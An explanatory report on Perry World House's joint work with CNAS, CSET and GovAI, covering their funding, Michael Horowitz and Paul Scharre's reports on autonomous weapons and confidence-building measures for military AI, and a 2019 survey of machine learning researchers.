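# Perry World House's joint work with CNAS, CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI

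## The four institutions and the people who link them

Perry World House is the global policy centre of the University of Pennsylvania, in Philadelphia. Its scholars study subjects from climate change to human rights, but they did much of their work on artificial intelligence (AI) and security with three outside bodies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defence think tank in Washington. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research group that began at Oxford. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. Between 2014 and the early 2020s, the collaborators produced several reports on military AI and a survey of machine learning researchers, and some of them went on to work at CSET or the Pentagon. The political scientist Michael C. Horowitz took part in nearly all of this work. It is therefore unclear whether the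 institutions were partners or a few people who knew each other happened to work at them.

### The university centre and its partners

Perry World House is named after Richard Perry, a trustee of the university, who with his wife Lisa gave $10 million for it. The gift also endowed a professorship, Penn Today reported, and Horowitz now holds that chair. The money came in 2013, and the law professor William Burke-White was the first director, according to Penn Today's report on the opening. Perry World House opened in September 2016, Krueger (2025) writes in a profile of Horowitz for the alumni magazine. Its mission, according to its *About* page, is to apply the university's academic knowledge to global policy problems. It does this through workshops, visiting policymakers, teaching and white papers.

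Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, has repeatedly funded Perry World House. The first grant provided $498,000 over two years, with Horowitz as principal investigator, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn’s Perry World House Awarded $498,000 for Work Focused on Global Policy*. Perry World House (2019) and Perry World House (2021) announced two more grants of $500,000 each. The last in the series, awarded in September 2025, was for six expert workshops, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *University of Pennsylvania*. The Carnegie grants funded contact between academics and policymakers in general, but a newer grant is more closely related to AI. In February 2026, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens gave $385,000 for a two-year project on nuclear competition between the United States and China and on common ground over the use of AI. Horowitz and his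 colleague Fiona Cunningham lead the project, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House receives $385,000 grant to research future nuclear landscape* (2026).

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in Washington in 2007. It is bipartisan, and its founders and researchers have held posts in the Defense and State Departments, the White House and the CIA. CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a full-time staff of 45 to 50, an operating budget of $13.6 million for fiscal year 2023, and seven research programmes. The technology and national security programme does the AI work. CNAS is funded by individuals, corporations, foundations and governments. It takes no institutional positions, so its publications, including Horowitz's, express only their authors' views.

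GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, when its researchers worked with Perry World House. It is now independent. It studies how governments, companies and international bodies should handle advanced AI, and gives equal weight to bringing people into the field. A June 2025 grant funded both research and a "talent pipeline", according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

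CSET opened in January 2019 at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service in Washington. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. CSET set out to track technology in countries that concern US policymakers, write briefings with practical options, and prepare people for policy jobs. One of its founders, Helen Toner, had been a research affiliate of GovAI while she studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing, so CSET and GovAI had a link independent of Perry World House. CSET depends on funders outside the university. One of its smaller funders is the Hewlett Foundation, which granted $275,000 for twelve months from October 2024, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University* page.

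### A funder in common

Money from one funder, Coefficient Giving, has reached all four institutions. The funder was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to its press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Good Ventures lists many of the same grants on its own site.

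CSET received by far the most. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years to launch it, then $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. The reasoning drew on CNAS. In *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report, the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig had argued that technological superiority is not the same thing as security, because it does nothing to prevent accidents or the unplanned effects of many systems interacting. Open Philanthropy agreed, and thought policymakers needed better advice on exactly that. It was also frank about how much rested on one man: if Matheny left, it wrote, it would have to reconsider its support. (He did leave, and Dewey Murdick, another of the founders, succeeded him.)

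The first grants to CNAS were small. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* records $116,744 in October 2020 for work by Paul Scharre, Horowitz's main co-author there. Open Philanthropy also gave $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on confidence-building measures for military AI. These are steps, such as notification, information-sharing or rules of conduct, that states take to make unintended war less likely. Horowitz and Scharre published a report on the same subject in 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists a much larger grant of $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, and Good Ventures lists a further $8.3 million, also over three years. The July 2022 grant comes to about $1.7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the CNAS budget for 2023. Horowitz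 had left CNAS by then.

GovAI received $450,000 in May 2020 to host two senior researchers and a postdoc, according to Open Philanthropy. A later grant from Open Philanthropy provided $2.5 million over two years, and the June 2025 grant provided another $2.8 million.

Penn's share was tiny by comparison, and it did not pay for work on AI. The university received $29,432 in August 2020, according to Good Ventures' *University of Pennsylvania — Geopolitical Forecasting Research (2020)*, and $132,181 in February 2021, according to Good Ventures' *University of Pennsylvania — Geopolitical Forecasting Research (2021)*. Both grants supported Horowitz's research on how the US government could use numerical forecasts of world events. A white paper on the same topic links the funder to Perry World House itself. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and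 Rosen (2022) thank Open Philanthropy for supporting its drafting. The institutions did share a funder, but these grants are poor evidence of a planned partnership, because most of the money went to bodies that would have worked on AI and security without Perry World House, and none of the grants has joint work with Perry World House as its stated purpose.

### The people

Horowitz earned his doctorate at Harvard and joined Penn in 2007. In his first book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that whether an armed force adopts an innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. He has written about drones, robotics and AI with much the same question in mind.

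Scharre came to CNAS from the Pentagon. In a press briefing (CNAS, *Transcript*, 2018), former deputy defense secretary Robert Work credited him with helping to write the department's first policy on lethal autonomous weapons. Scharre ran CNAS's technology and national security programme at the time and later became executive vice president and director of studies. Allan Dafoe, also a political scientist, led GovAI during its Oxford years and ran the researcher survey with Horowitz and others. He later moved to the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Lauren Kahn worked for Horowitz as an undergraduate research assistant at Penn, graduated in 2019 and later joined CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who worked at GovAI and then at CSET, co-authored the part of the survey on immigration.

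The publications listed in Horowitz's 2024 CV give a rough measure of how close these ties were. He wrote about twenty with Kahn, fifteen with Scharre over seven years, and three with Dafoe, all from the same survey. By this count, the link to CNAS was a long working partnership between Horowitz and Scharre, while the link to GovAI was a single project.

The same CV gives the dates of his posts:

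| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | Non-resident fellow, CNAS |
| 2014–2021 | Adjunct senior fellow, CNAS, and research director of its AI and national security task force |
| 2015–2019 | Associate director, Perry World House |
| 2019–2020 | Interim director, Perry World House |
| 2020–2022 | Director, Perry World House |
| April 2022–August 2024 | US Department of Defense |
| 2024 onwards | Director, Perry World House |

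He still led the centre in early 2026, when The Daily Pennsylvanian called him its faculty director. His first CNAS fellowship began in the year Campbell and Flournoy founded CNAS, nine years before Perry World House opened. He was also a senior fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute from 2008 to 2021 and a senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies from 2014 to 2019, and he consulted for the Pentagon's policy office for most of that time. Scholars of security policy often hold several such posts, so a fellowship alone is weak evidence of how closely two institutions worked together.

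### The adjunct post and the first papers on autonomous weapons

Horowitz was an adjunct senior fellow in the technology and national security programme, according to CNAS's *Michael Horowitz* profile. An adjunct senior fellow works part-time at a think tank alongside a main job elsewhere. Between November 2014 and August 2015, he and Scharre published three CNAS papers, one of them with Kelley Sayler, and five articles for a wider public on weapons that choose their own targets. The articles appeared in outlets including *Politico* and *The New York Times*.

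The three papers came out when they did because diplomats at the United Nations had begun to discuss whether to ban autonomous weapons. One of the papers was a primer for the delegates. Much of the argument was about definitions. The usual short definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, but "selects" is ambiguous. Armed forces have for decades used homing missiles, which steer themselves to their targets. A ban would cover a large part of every modern arsenal if steering counts as selecting, but no existing weapons if the definition requires something like human judgement.

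In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (February 2015), Horowitz and Scharre distinguished autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether a human chooses the specific targets. A weapon is autonomous if its makers intend it, once activated, to engage targets that no human has individually decided to attack. It is semi-autonomous if a person has picked the target, or a specific group of targets, and the machine only carries out the attack. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous. They also had a category for autonomous weapons that a human supervisor watches and can stop.

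This test is usable because it depends on whether somebody made a particular decision. It is also similar to the Pentagon's approach, which is unsurprising. Scharre had worked on that policy, and Colin Kahl, later Horowitz's superior, told Krueger that Horowitz had helped draft one of the department's first directives on autonomous weapons during a fellowship there. Someone who wants a broad ban could fairly object that the definition excludes most weapons now in service. The reply is that few states would have signed a treaty against weapons that every major power already owns.

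*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (March 2015) took up a phrase central to campaigners' case for a ban. They wanted states to promise that humans would keep "meaningful" control over attacks, but few had said what would make control meaningful. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three conditions: the people who use the weapon make informed and conscious decisions about its use; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the designers have tested the weapon, and the armed force has trained its operators, well enough that they can control it effectively. The last condition makes control depend partly on work done before the weapon is fired. On this account, a soldier who presses the button with no idea how the system will behave does not have meaningful control, but one who understands the limits of a well-tested weapon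 may have it even if the weapon carries out the rest of the attack itself.

Perry World House had little to do with these papers. Horowitz became its associate director in 2015, but its building didn't open until the following year, and he worked on the papers as a Penn professor who also held a position at a Washington think tank. The same is true of the only other CNAS report he co-wrote before 2018, a study of drone exports for the incoming Trump administration, written with Scharre and three others.

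CNAS widened its interest from autonomous weapons to AI as a whole in about 2017, with a multi-year initiative on AI and global security. On 15 March 2018 it launched the task force on which Horowitz served as research director. Work and Andrew Moore, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and Scharre was executive director. At the launch, CNAS said the group of former officials, company leaders and academics would examine how the United States could stay ahead in AI research, how the government could buy and use the technology, and how to counter its misuse by others. The group would also consider safety, and Scharre said that American military uses should be robust and comply with the laws of armed conflict. Work expected the task force to finish in 18 months and compared AI to the space race. By the end of July CNAS had published three papers by Horowitz and Scharre,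 two of them with other co-authors.

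## Two CNAS reports written with Paul Scharre

Horowitz and Scharre wrote the third of the 2018 papers, CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, with Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, and the AI policy analyst Gregory Allen. It examined which countries AI would make more powerful. In January 2021 Horowitz and Scharre published a report on how rival armed forces could use AI without getting into a war that none of them wanted.

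### AI as a source of national power

In the 2018 report, Scharre and his three co-authors called AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy rather than in one product or weapon. They thought it had more in common with electricity or the internal combustion engine than with a nuclear bomb or a battleship. Electricity changed how armed forces fought by giving them radio and radar, but replacing burning fuses with electrical detonators made little difference. They expected the effects of AI to be just as uneven.

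The combustion engine made access to oil a source of national power. The authors wondered what would be the equivalent for AI, admitted that it was too early to know, and proposed six candidates:

- Data of the right kind. One barrel of refined oil is much like another, but a huge store of phone records is useless for training a system to read satellite images.
- Talent. People with new doctorates in the field could often earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
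- Computing power, which developers need in order to train advanced systems.
- Organisations with the incentives, staff and strategy to adopt AI.
- Cooperation between governments and the private companies that lead the field. The authors thought China had a significant edge here.
- Willingness to act. A country that restricts the use of health data to protect privacy, for example, may give up some useful applications.

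The report doesn't weight the six elements, so readers can't use the list to tell whether a country with plenty of data and few engineers is ahead of one with many engineers and little data.

They were more definite about the value of using a technology well, and their best example is the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it with HMS *Furious*, but the Royal Navy already led the world in battleships and saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The United States and Japan, rising powers that had to plan for war across the Pacific, realised that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield. Carriers then ended the dominance of the battleship within a generation. Britain lost its advantage because the best use of carriers required a navy to organise itself around them. Horowitz had made much the same argument about military innovation in *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

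A lead also lasts longer if others can't copy the technology. Stealth gave the United States an advantage for a generation, partly because it was a discrete technology with only military uses. Software usually spreads faster. Horowitz and his co-authors thought AI resembled both. Training a cutting-edge system takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so few organisations can afford it. Running the trained system may take far less hardware, and researchers were already putting trained models online for free. The authors therefore expected AI systems to be expensive to train but, in some cases, easy to copy, though much would depend on whether their creators were willing to export them. They also expected image recognition, which has commercial uses, to spread faster than battle management, which mostly interests armies.

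Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, test this forecast. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). An organisation that could never afford to train such a model can now download one that is only months behind the leaders, much as the authors expected.

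Their caveat about the creators has held up too. The lag is short because Chinese companies paid to train their own models and then gave them away. The most innovative American laboratories prefer to keep theirs closed, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). The Chinese companies may stop giving models away, since Beijing has announced draft export controls that signal a possible move away from open weights, according to CNAS (2026). The 2018 authors did not discuss adversarial distillation, in which a developer gains unauthorised access to a closed model and extracts its capabilities for its own model. CNAS analysts accuse Chinese developers of doing this to American models. Such copying weakens the caveat somewhat because it happens without the creator's consent. None of these figures covers purely military systems, so they can't show whether battle management spreads as slowly as the authors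 expected.

### How military AI could start an unwanted war

The 2018 report also warned that sharp competition could lead countries to neglect safety. Scharre and Horowitz returned to that concern in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Carnegie Corporation, which also funds Perry World House, paid for the two-year project behind it, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*. The project held workshops in Washington, at Oxford, at Stanford and online. Helen Toner of CSET reviewed the 2021 report, and Lauren Kahn helped to produce it. The report mentions Perry World House only as the place where Horowitz worked.

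Scharre and Horowitz described three sources of risk. One is that AI could change the character of war even if it works perfectly. If machines fight faster than people can follow, each side has a reason to hand decisions to machines, because the other side might do so first. Some Chinese writers call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". An accident that would normally stay small, such as an attack on the wrong target, could then grow into a major battle before anyone had time to stop it. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows without any leader deciding that it should. AI could also make it harder to judge a rival's strength, because more of that strength would lie in software, though Scharre and Horowitz conceded that AI could instead make this easier by improving intelligence.

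AI's limits are another source of risk. Machine learning needs large amounts of data, which don't exist for rare events such as a nuclear attack, and a system that does well in the laboratory may fail when conditions change. Test and evaluation (T&E), the checks a military runs on a system before and during its use, should catch such faults. But a military that fears falling behind may cut testing short, and its rivals may then do the same. Scharre and Horowitz worried more about this "race to the bottom" on safety than about an AI arms race, talk of which they considered overblown because military spending on AI was still modest.

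They also thought that machines lacked judgement. A human commander can understand an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, they argued, but an autonomous ship will follow its programming. This argument is now dated, because language models can follow loosely worded instructions, though it is less clear that they would interpret such an order reliably in a crisis unlike anything in their training data. Their point about communications is less dated. If an autonomous vehicle has lost contact with its operators, nobody can recall it when leaders agree to a ceasefire.

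Finally, some missions are dangerous even if the AI does what its makers intended. The main example is nuclear operations, including early warning of an attack. Older warning systems have produced false alarms, and an officer could believe the next one because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Autonomous weapons also make an adversary's intentions harder to read. If one fires on a foreign ship, the victim can't easily tell whether a political leader intended the attack.

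### Thirteen confidence-building measures

Scharre and Horowitz looked to the Cold War for remedies. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 convinced Washington and Moscow that they might fight a nuclear war by mistake. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to reduce dangerous encounters between their navies. A conference in Helsinki in 1975 made confidence-building measures (CBMs) a formal part of diplomacy. A CBM requires less of a state than arms control does, because the state doesn't have to give up a weapon. It depends on a shared interest in avoiding accidental war.

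CBMs have had mixed results elsewhere. India and China had several for their disputed border but still fought there in 2020. However, both sides mostly avoided firearms, as earlier agreements required, and Scharre and Horowitz thought this had probably reduced deaths. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that Cold War-style measures were unlikely to succeed today unless states adapted them.

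The 2021 report covers thirteen possible CBMs. Four are broad, seven respond to the limits of AI, and two concern nuclear weapons. The authors gave drawbacks for all of them:

| Group | Measure | A drawback the authors raised |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Promote norms, for example by publishing principles for military AI | Principles ring hollow if a state's conduct contradicts them |
| Broad | Track II dialogues: talks between experts of different countries who do not hold government office | The experts cannot commit their governments |
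| Broad | Direct talks between armed forces | They are hardest to hold when trust is low |
| Broad | A code of conduct | A state that restrains itself is exposed if others cheat |
| Limits of AI | Public statements by leaders on the importance of T&E | Too much emphasis on testing could discourage experiments |
| Limits of AI | Openness about how T&E works | Adversaries could learn to build better systems |
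| Limits of AI | International T&E standards | Nobody could enforce or verify them |
| Limits of AI | Shared civilian research on AI safety | The results could also improve an adversary's weapons |
| Limits of AI | An international autonomous incidents agreement | States may gain by breaking the rules |
| Limits of AI | Markings that show how autonomous a system is | Others could misread the markings, or states could fake them |
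| Limits of AI | Areas closed to autonomous systems | States dispute who owns the riskiest areas |
| Nuclear | Human control over every launch decision | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want automatic retaliation |
| Nuclear | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines or other reusable platforms | Some states may want platforms that can stay in the air or at sea for very long periods |

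The objection to sharing knowledge about T&E applies only if the sharing works. Adversaries who learn from it may have fewer accidents, but their weapons may also work better in a war. Scharre and Horowitz said that states would have to weigh the two dangers, but did not say which was greater. That probably depends on timing. During a standoff, a malfunctioning drone could start a war that neither side wants, but once the war has begun, an enemy's malfunctions are an advantage.

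The rule on nuclear launches has a different weakness. The authors expected most states to sign only if they already kept humans in charge, which makes agreement easier to reach but means it would change little in practice. The authors thought it could still open a dialogue with newer nuclear powers.

Scharre and Horowitz presented all thirteen measures as "preliminary concepts" for further study and said they were not advocating any in particular.

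### The autonomous incidents agreement

The authors described an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement, in more detail than most of the other measures. The original restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set out ways for the two navies to signal the presence of submarines and the movements of ships, and required regular consultations. A version for autonomous systems would set rules for their behaviour near other countries' forces, mainly at sea and in the air. States could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and set up a military hotline for questions about an incident.

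AI arms control is hard to verify because inspectors can't tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it, and its owner is unlikely to show them the code. Rules about behaviour largely avoid this problem. If states agreed that an autonomous ship may fire only when somebody fires at it first, other navies could see whether the ship kept to the rule without knowing anything about its software. The authors suggested that the result could be stable if every country followed the rule. But a ship's good conduct in peacetime is weak evidence of what it would do in a war or after a software update.

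States would also need a reason to keep following the rules when doing so hurt them. Scharre and Horowitz used the example of prize law, the old rules on how warships and privateers could attack and seize other ships. Captains at sea were out of touch with their governments, so they too operated with a high degree of autonomy, and prize law governed what they could do for centuries. Submarines, however, had to surface to comply, which let their targets attack them. In the First World War the temptation to ignore the rules was too strong, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. An agreement on autonomous systems could fail in the same way if obeying it put a weapon at a serious disadvantage.

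The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their forces have continued, which is a more recent reason for caution. Scharre and Horowitz still saw these agreements as something to build on, and noted that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had called in 2020 for CBMs that covered military AI.

### The panel of March 2021

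On 5 March 2021 Scharre chaired a discussion of CBMs with Horowitz, Toner and Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). That same week the National Security Commission on AI, which was appointed by Congress, had published its final report. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz was pleased that the commission had included some of the CBMs he and Scharre had proposed. Both men had consulted for the commission, so its support was not entirely independent.

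Toner added a risk that Scharre and Horowitz had not stressed: large countries may develop weapons, such as autonomous drones, that mostly help smaller actors. She called human control of nuclear weapons a "no brainer" and also favoured talks between armed forces and standards for testing. She disagreed with Horowitz about how candid the Pentagon was. She thought it was an "open secret" that machine learning systems were not reliable enough for the battlefield, and asked why the Pentagon didn't say so more loudly. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon understood the problem better than outsiders assumed, and that the best evidence was how few risky systems it had deployed. Scharre, whose view was closer to Toner's, thought engineers in the department probably understood the limits but senior leaders mostly wanted to go faster. Horowitz's evidence was reasonable for 2021, but the Pentagon may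 have held back only because the technology was not ready, and its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure.

Vignard focused mainly on what diplomacy could achieve. She thought the UN was unlikely to produce new binding rules because of relations between the major powers and because the pandemic had stopped many meetings. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons might therefore negotiate one outside the UN, but she expected the countries most advanced in AI to reject it. That would leave states to rely on CBMs instead. She wanted to begin with public declarations and rules that states had already accepted, such as the legal reviews of new weapons under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

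An audience member asked how anyone could verify that a country had kept AI out of its nuclear decisions. Nobody on the panel had a good answer. Toner mentioned early research at CSET on technical verification methods, and she, Horowitz and Vignard agreed that declarations could be useful even without verification. In reply to the objection about helping adversaries, Toner said that during the Cold War the United States had given the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Sharing made sense because it reduced a danger to both countries. Sharing is more difficult with AI because a method that makes a system safer may also make it a better weapon.

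### What Horowitz and CNAS argue now

Horowitz returned to these questions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026). He still supports CBMs, human control of nuclear launches and an autonomous incidents agreement, but is more modest about the last. In 2021 he and Scharre cited the "perceived success" of the 1972 agreement; he now writes that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". He also puts more weight on sharing information about deployments than on rules of behaviour, and expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. He still worries about helping adversaries. He suggests that the easiest measures would be modern equivalents of permissive action links, but says it is unclear how these would work.

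The main addition is a theory of when AI makes nuclear war more likely. Horowitz divides the life of a technology into three stages. At first people trust it too much, which encourages automation bias. Then, perhaps after accidents, they trust it too little even though it has improved. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. The first stage is the most dangerous, because a country might rely on a faulty warning system. But too little trust in the second stage can also be harmful, because a good system could detect missiles sooner and give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre had treated speed mostly as a danger.

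He also argues that a country's choices will depend on its confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident country has little reason to take risks with AI, but one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders may find automation tempting. This would explain why American generals have been wary of uncrewed nuclear bombers while Russians have shown interest in them. But these cases were known before he proposed the theory, so they are a weak test of it. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

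The nuclear measure has come closest to adoption. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler urged Donald Trump to reaffirm this, have officials work out what human control means in practice, and extend the talks to conventional weapons. They asked, for example, what should happen if an autonomous ship from one country collides with another country's ship, which is the kind of case the incidents agreement was supposed to handle. They acknowledged that China had a poor record of keeping such promises, but argued that the United States had little to lose because it already had a policy on military AI. Support for talks at CNAS goes together with support for competition, as other analysts there want tighter controls on the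 sale of chipmaking equipment to China.

The two governments have since taken some of these steps. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Shortly before, experts in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries had urged both governments to prepare for AI crises (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings that draw on the 1998 maritime agreement, which Scharre and Horowitz had cited as both a precedent and a warning.

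In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, as Stokes and Remler had hoped. But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

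## The survey of machine learning researchers with GovAI

While he was working with Scharre, Horowitz helped design a survey of AI researchers. GovAI ran it in late 2019 and received 524 responses, and the team published four papers on the results in 2021 and 2022. The authors came mainly from GovAI, Perry World House and Cornell University. Baobao Zhang, then a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell, was first author of two of the papers. Remco Zwetsloot of CSET joined for the other two, on immigration, and was first author of both.

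### Who answered

The team emailed 3,030 people. Most had presented a paper in 2018 at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) or ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), two of the leading meetings in the field. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) argued that it matters what such researchers think, because they are close enough to the technology to notice new risks and can choose whom to work for. Choosing these conferences also let the team compare the answers with those from 2016, when Katja Grace, Dafoe, Zhang and others had surveyed authors from the 2015 meetings. The team wrote to those earlier respondents again. It compared researchers' views with the public's using a survey of 2,000 American adults that Zhang and Dafoe had run in 2018.

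Most answers arrived between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Because of a technical error, some people had not seen all the questions, so the team sent out a corrected version in March 2020. The response rate was 17%. (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give 20%, because they divide the 524 responses by the 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences alone.)

A low response rate matters if the people who reply differ from those who don't. To check for this, the team looked up 446 non-respondents online. The two groups came from much the same parts of the world, but 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of non-respondents, and 33% were doctoral students, compared with 20%. Respondents also had fewer influential publications. The survey therefore somewhat underrepresents senior researchers and probably those who build products for companies.

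The team couldn't make the same check for attitudes. Somebody who dislikes military work may be more willing to spend 17 minutes on questions about ethics. Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021) similarly warned in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* that people with a low opinion of the United States or Britain might ignore a survey from universities there. Outsiders can't check either, because the team promised respondents privacy and did not release their individual answers.

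### Trust, safety and military work

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among technology companies, respondents had relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and little in Facebook or the Chinese firms.

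The researchers trusted armed forces much less. Respondents who worked in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56 and the UN only 1.06. The comparison is rough because the public had answered a slightly different question a year earlier. Each researcher also saw only five organisations from the list, so the 0.73 is based on 56 answers. But the gap is wide enough that neither problem is likely to explain it.

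The researchers also considered it less important than the public did to manage the risks of competition between the United States and China, the main subject of Horowitz's work at CNAS. Asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues over the next ten years, they rated almost all of them at about 2.5 out of 3. They gave US-China competition 1.77, the lowest score, while the public gave it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the wording might explain the low score, since a researcher could think the risks were real but doubt that companies and governments would reduce them by "carefully" managing them.

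Of the researchers surveyed, 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority than it had at the time. In 2016 the figure was 47%, but the two surveys defined the field differently. The 2016 definition covered work whose main aim was to reduce risk rather than to make systems more capable. The 2019 definition included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which many researchers would consider part of ordinary good engineering. Some of the increase may therefore come from the new definition.

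A majority (59%) agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review, though only 20% agreed strongly. The questionnaire defined this as a serious discussion about the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work, lasting at least an hour, involving the lead and senior authors, and capable of changing what they published. OpenAI had recently delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Still, 84% of respondents thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods. Only 22% thought they must always share the trained model, as developers of open-weight models now do.

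The questions on military work were closest to Horowitz's field. Each respondent saw two of three uses of AI and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on them. Averages are on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Use | Average | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
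| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

The answers suggest that many researchers objected to particular uses rather than to the military as a customer. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Saying so in a survey is much easier than resigning, but there was some precedent for protest. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse images, and Google did not renew its contract. Of the respondents, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

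The questionnaire used roughly the usual short definition of lethal autonomous weapons, without Horowitz and Scharre's test of whether a person had chosen the specific targets. Some respondents may have imagined a missile that homes in on a ship that a person has chosen, and others a drone that hunts for people. The 58% therefore shows strong feeling about the idea of such weapons, but doesn't show which ones researchers would refuse to build.

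*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 study whose participants accepted AI in military logistics but not in decisions to kill, much like the researchers surveyed in 2019. In contrast, a Japanese survey in the same review, Arai and Matsumoto (2024), found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology and no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. Both studies concern the public, so they can't show whether researchers have changed their minds.

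*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares AI researchers with the public, as the 2019 survey did, but is about whether AI systems could have experiences of their own. In one experiment, about 20% of researchers were opposed when they had no information about safeguards against painful experiences in an AI system, compared with 56% of those told that there were none. Telling researchers that safeguards existed barely changed the average from that of the group with no information. On safety, *Expert Survey* (2025) was more practical than the 2019 survey, asking which lines of research on reliability and security deserved priority. It concentrated on what funders could do soon, and acknowledges that this may have counted against long-term projects that need more than $10 million.

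### Where researchers would move

The immigration results first appeared in the January 2021 report that Perry World House published with the Future of Humanity Institute, then GovAI's home. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) presented them in *Skilled and Mobile* at a conference on AI and ethics that May. Respondents named the countries they had a more than 25% chance of moving to within three years. They could name several, and the team left out each person's current country.

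| Country | Non-residents who might move there | Residents who thought visa problems seriously harmed AI research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 44% |
| Canada | 28% | 29% |
| Switzerland | 25% | 10–18% |
| France | 16% | 10–18% |
| China | 10% | 16% |

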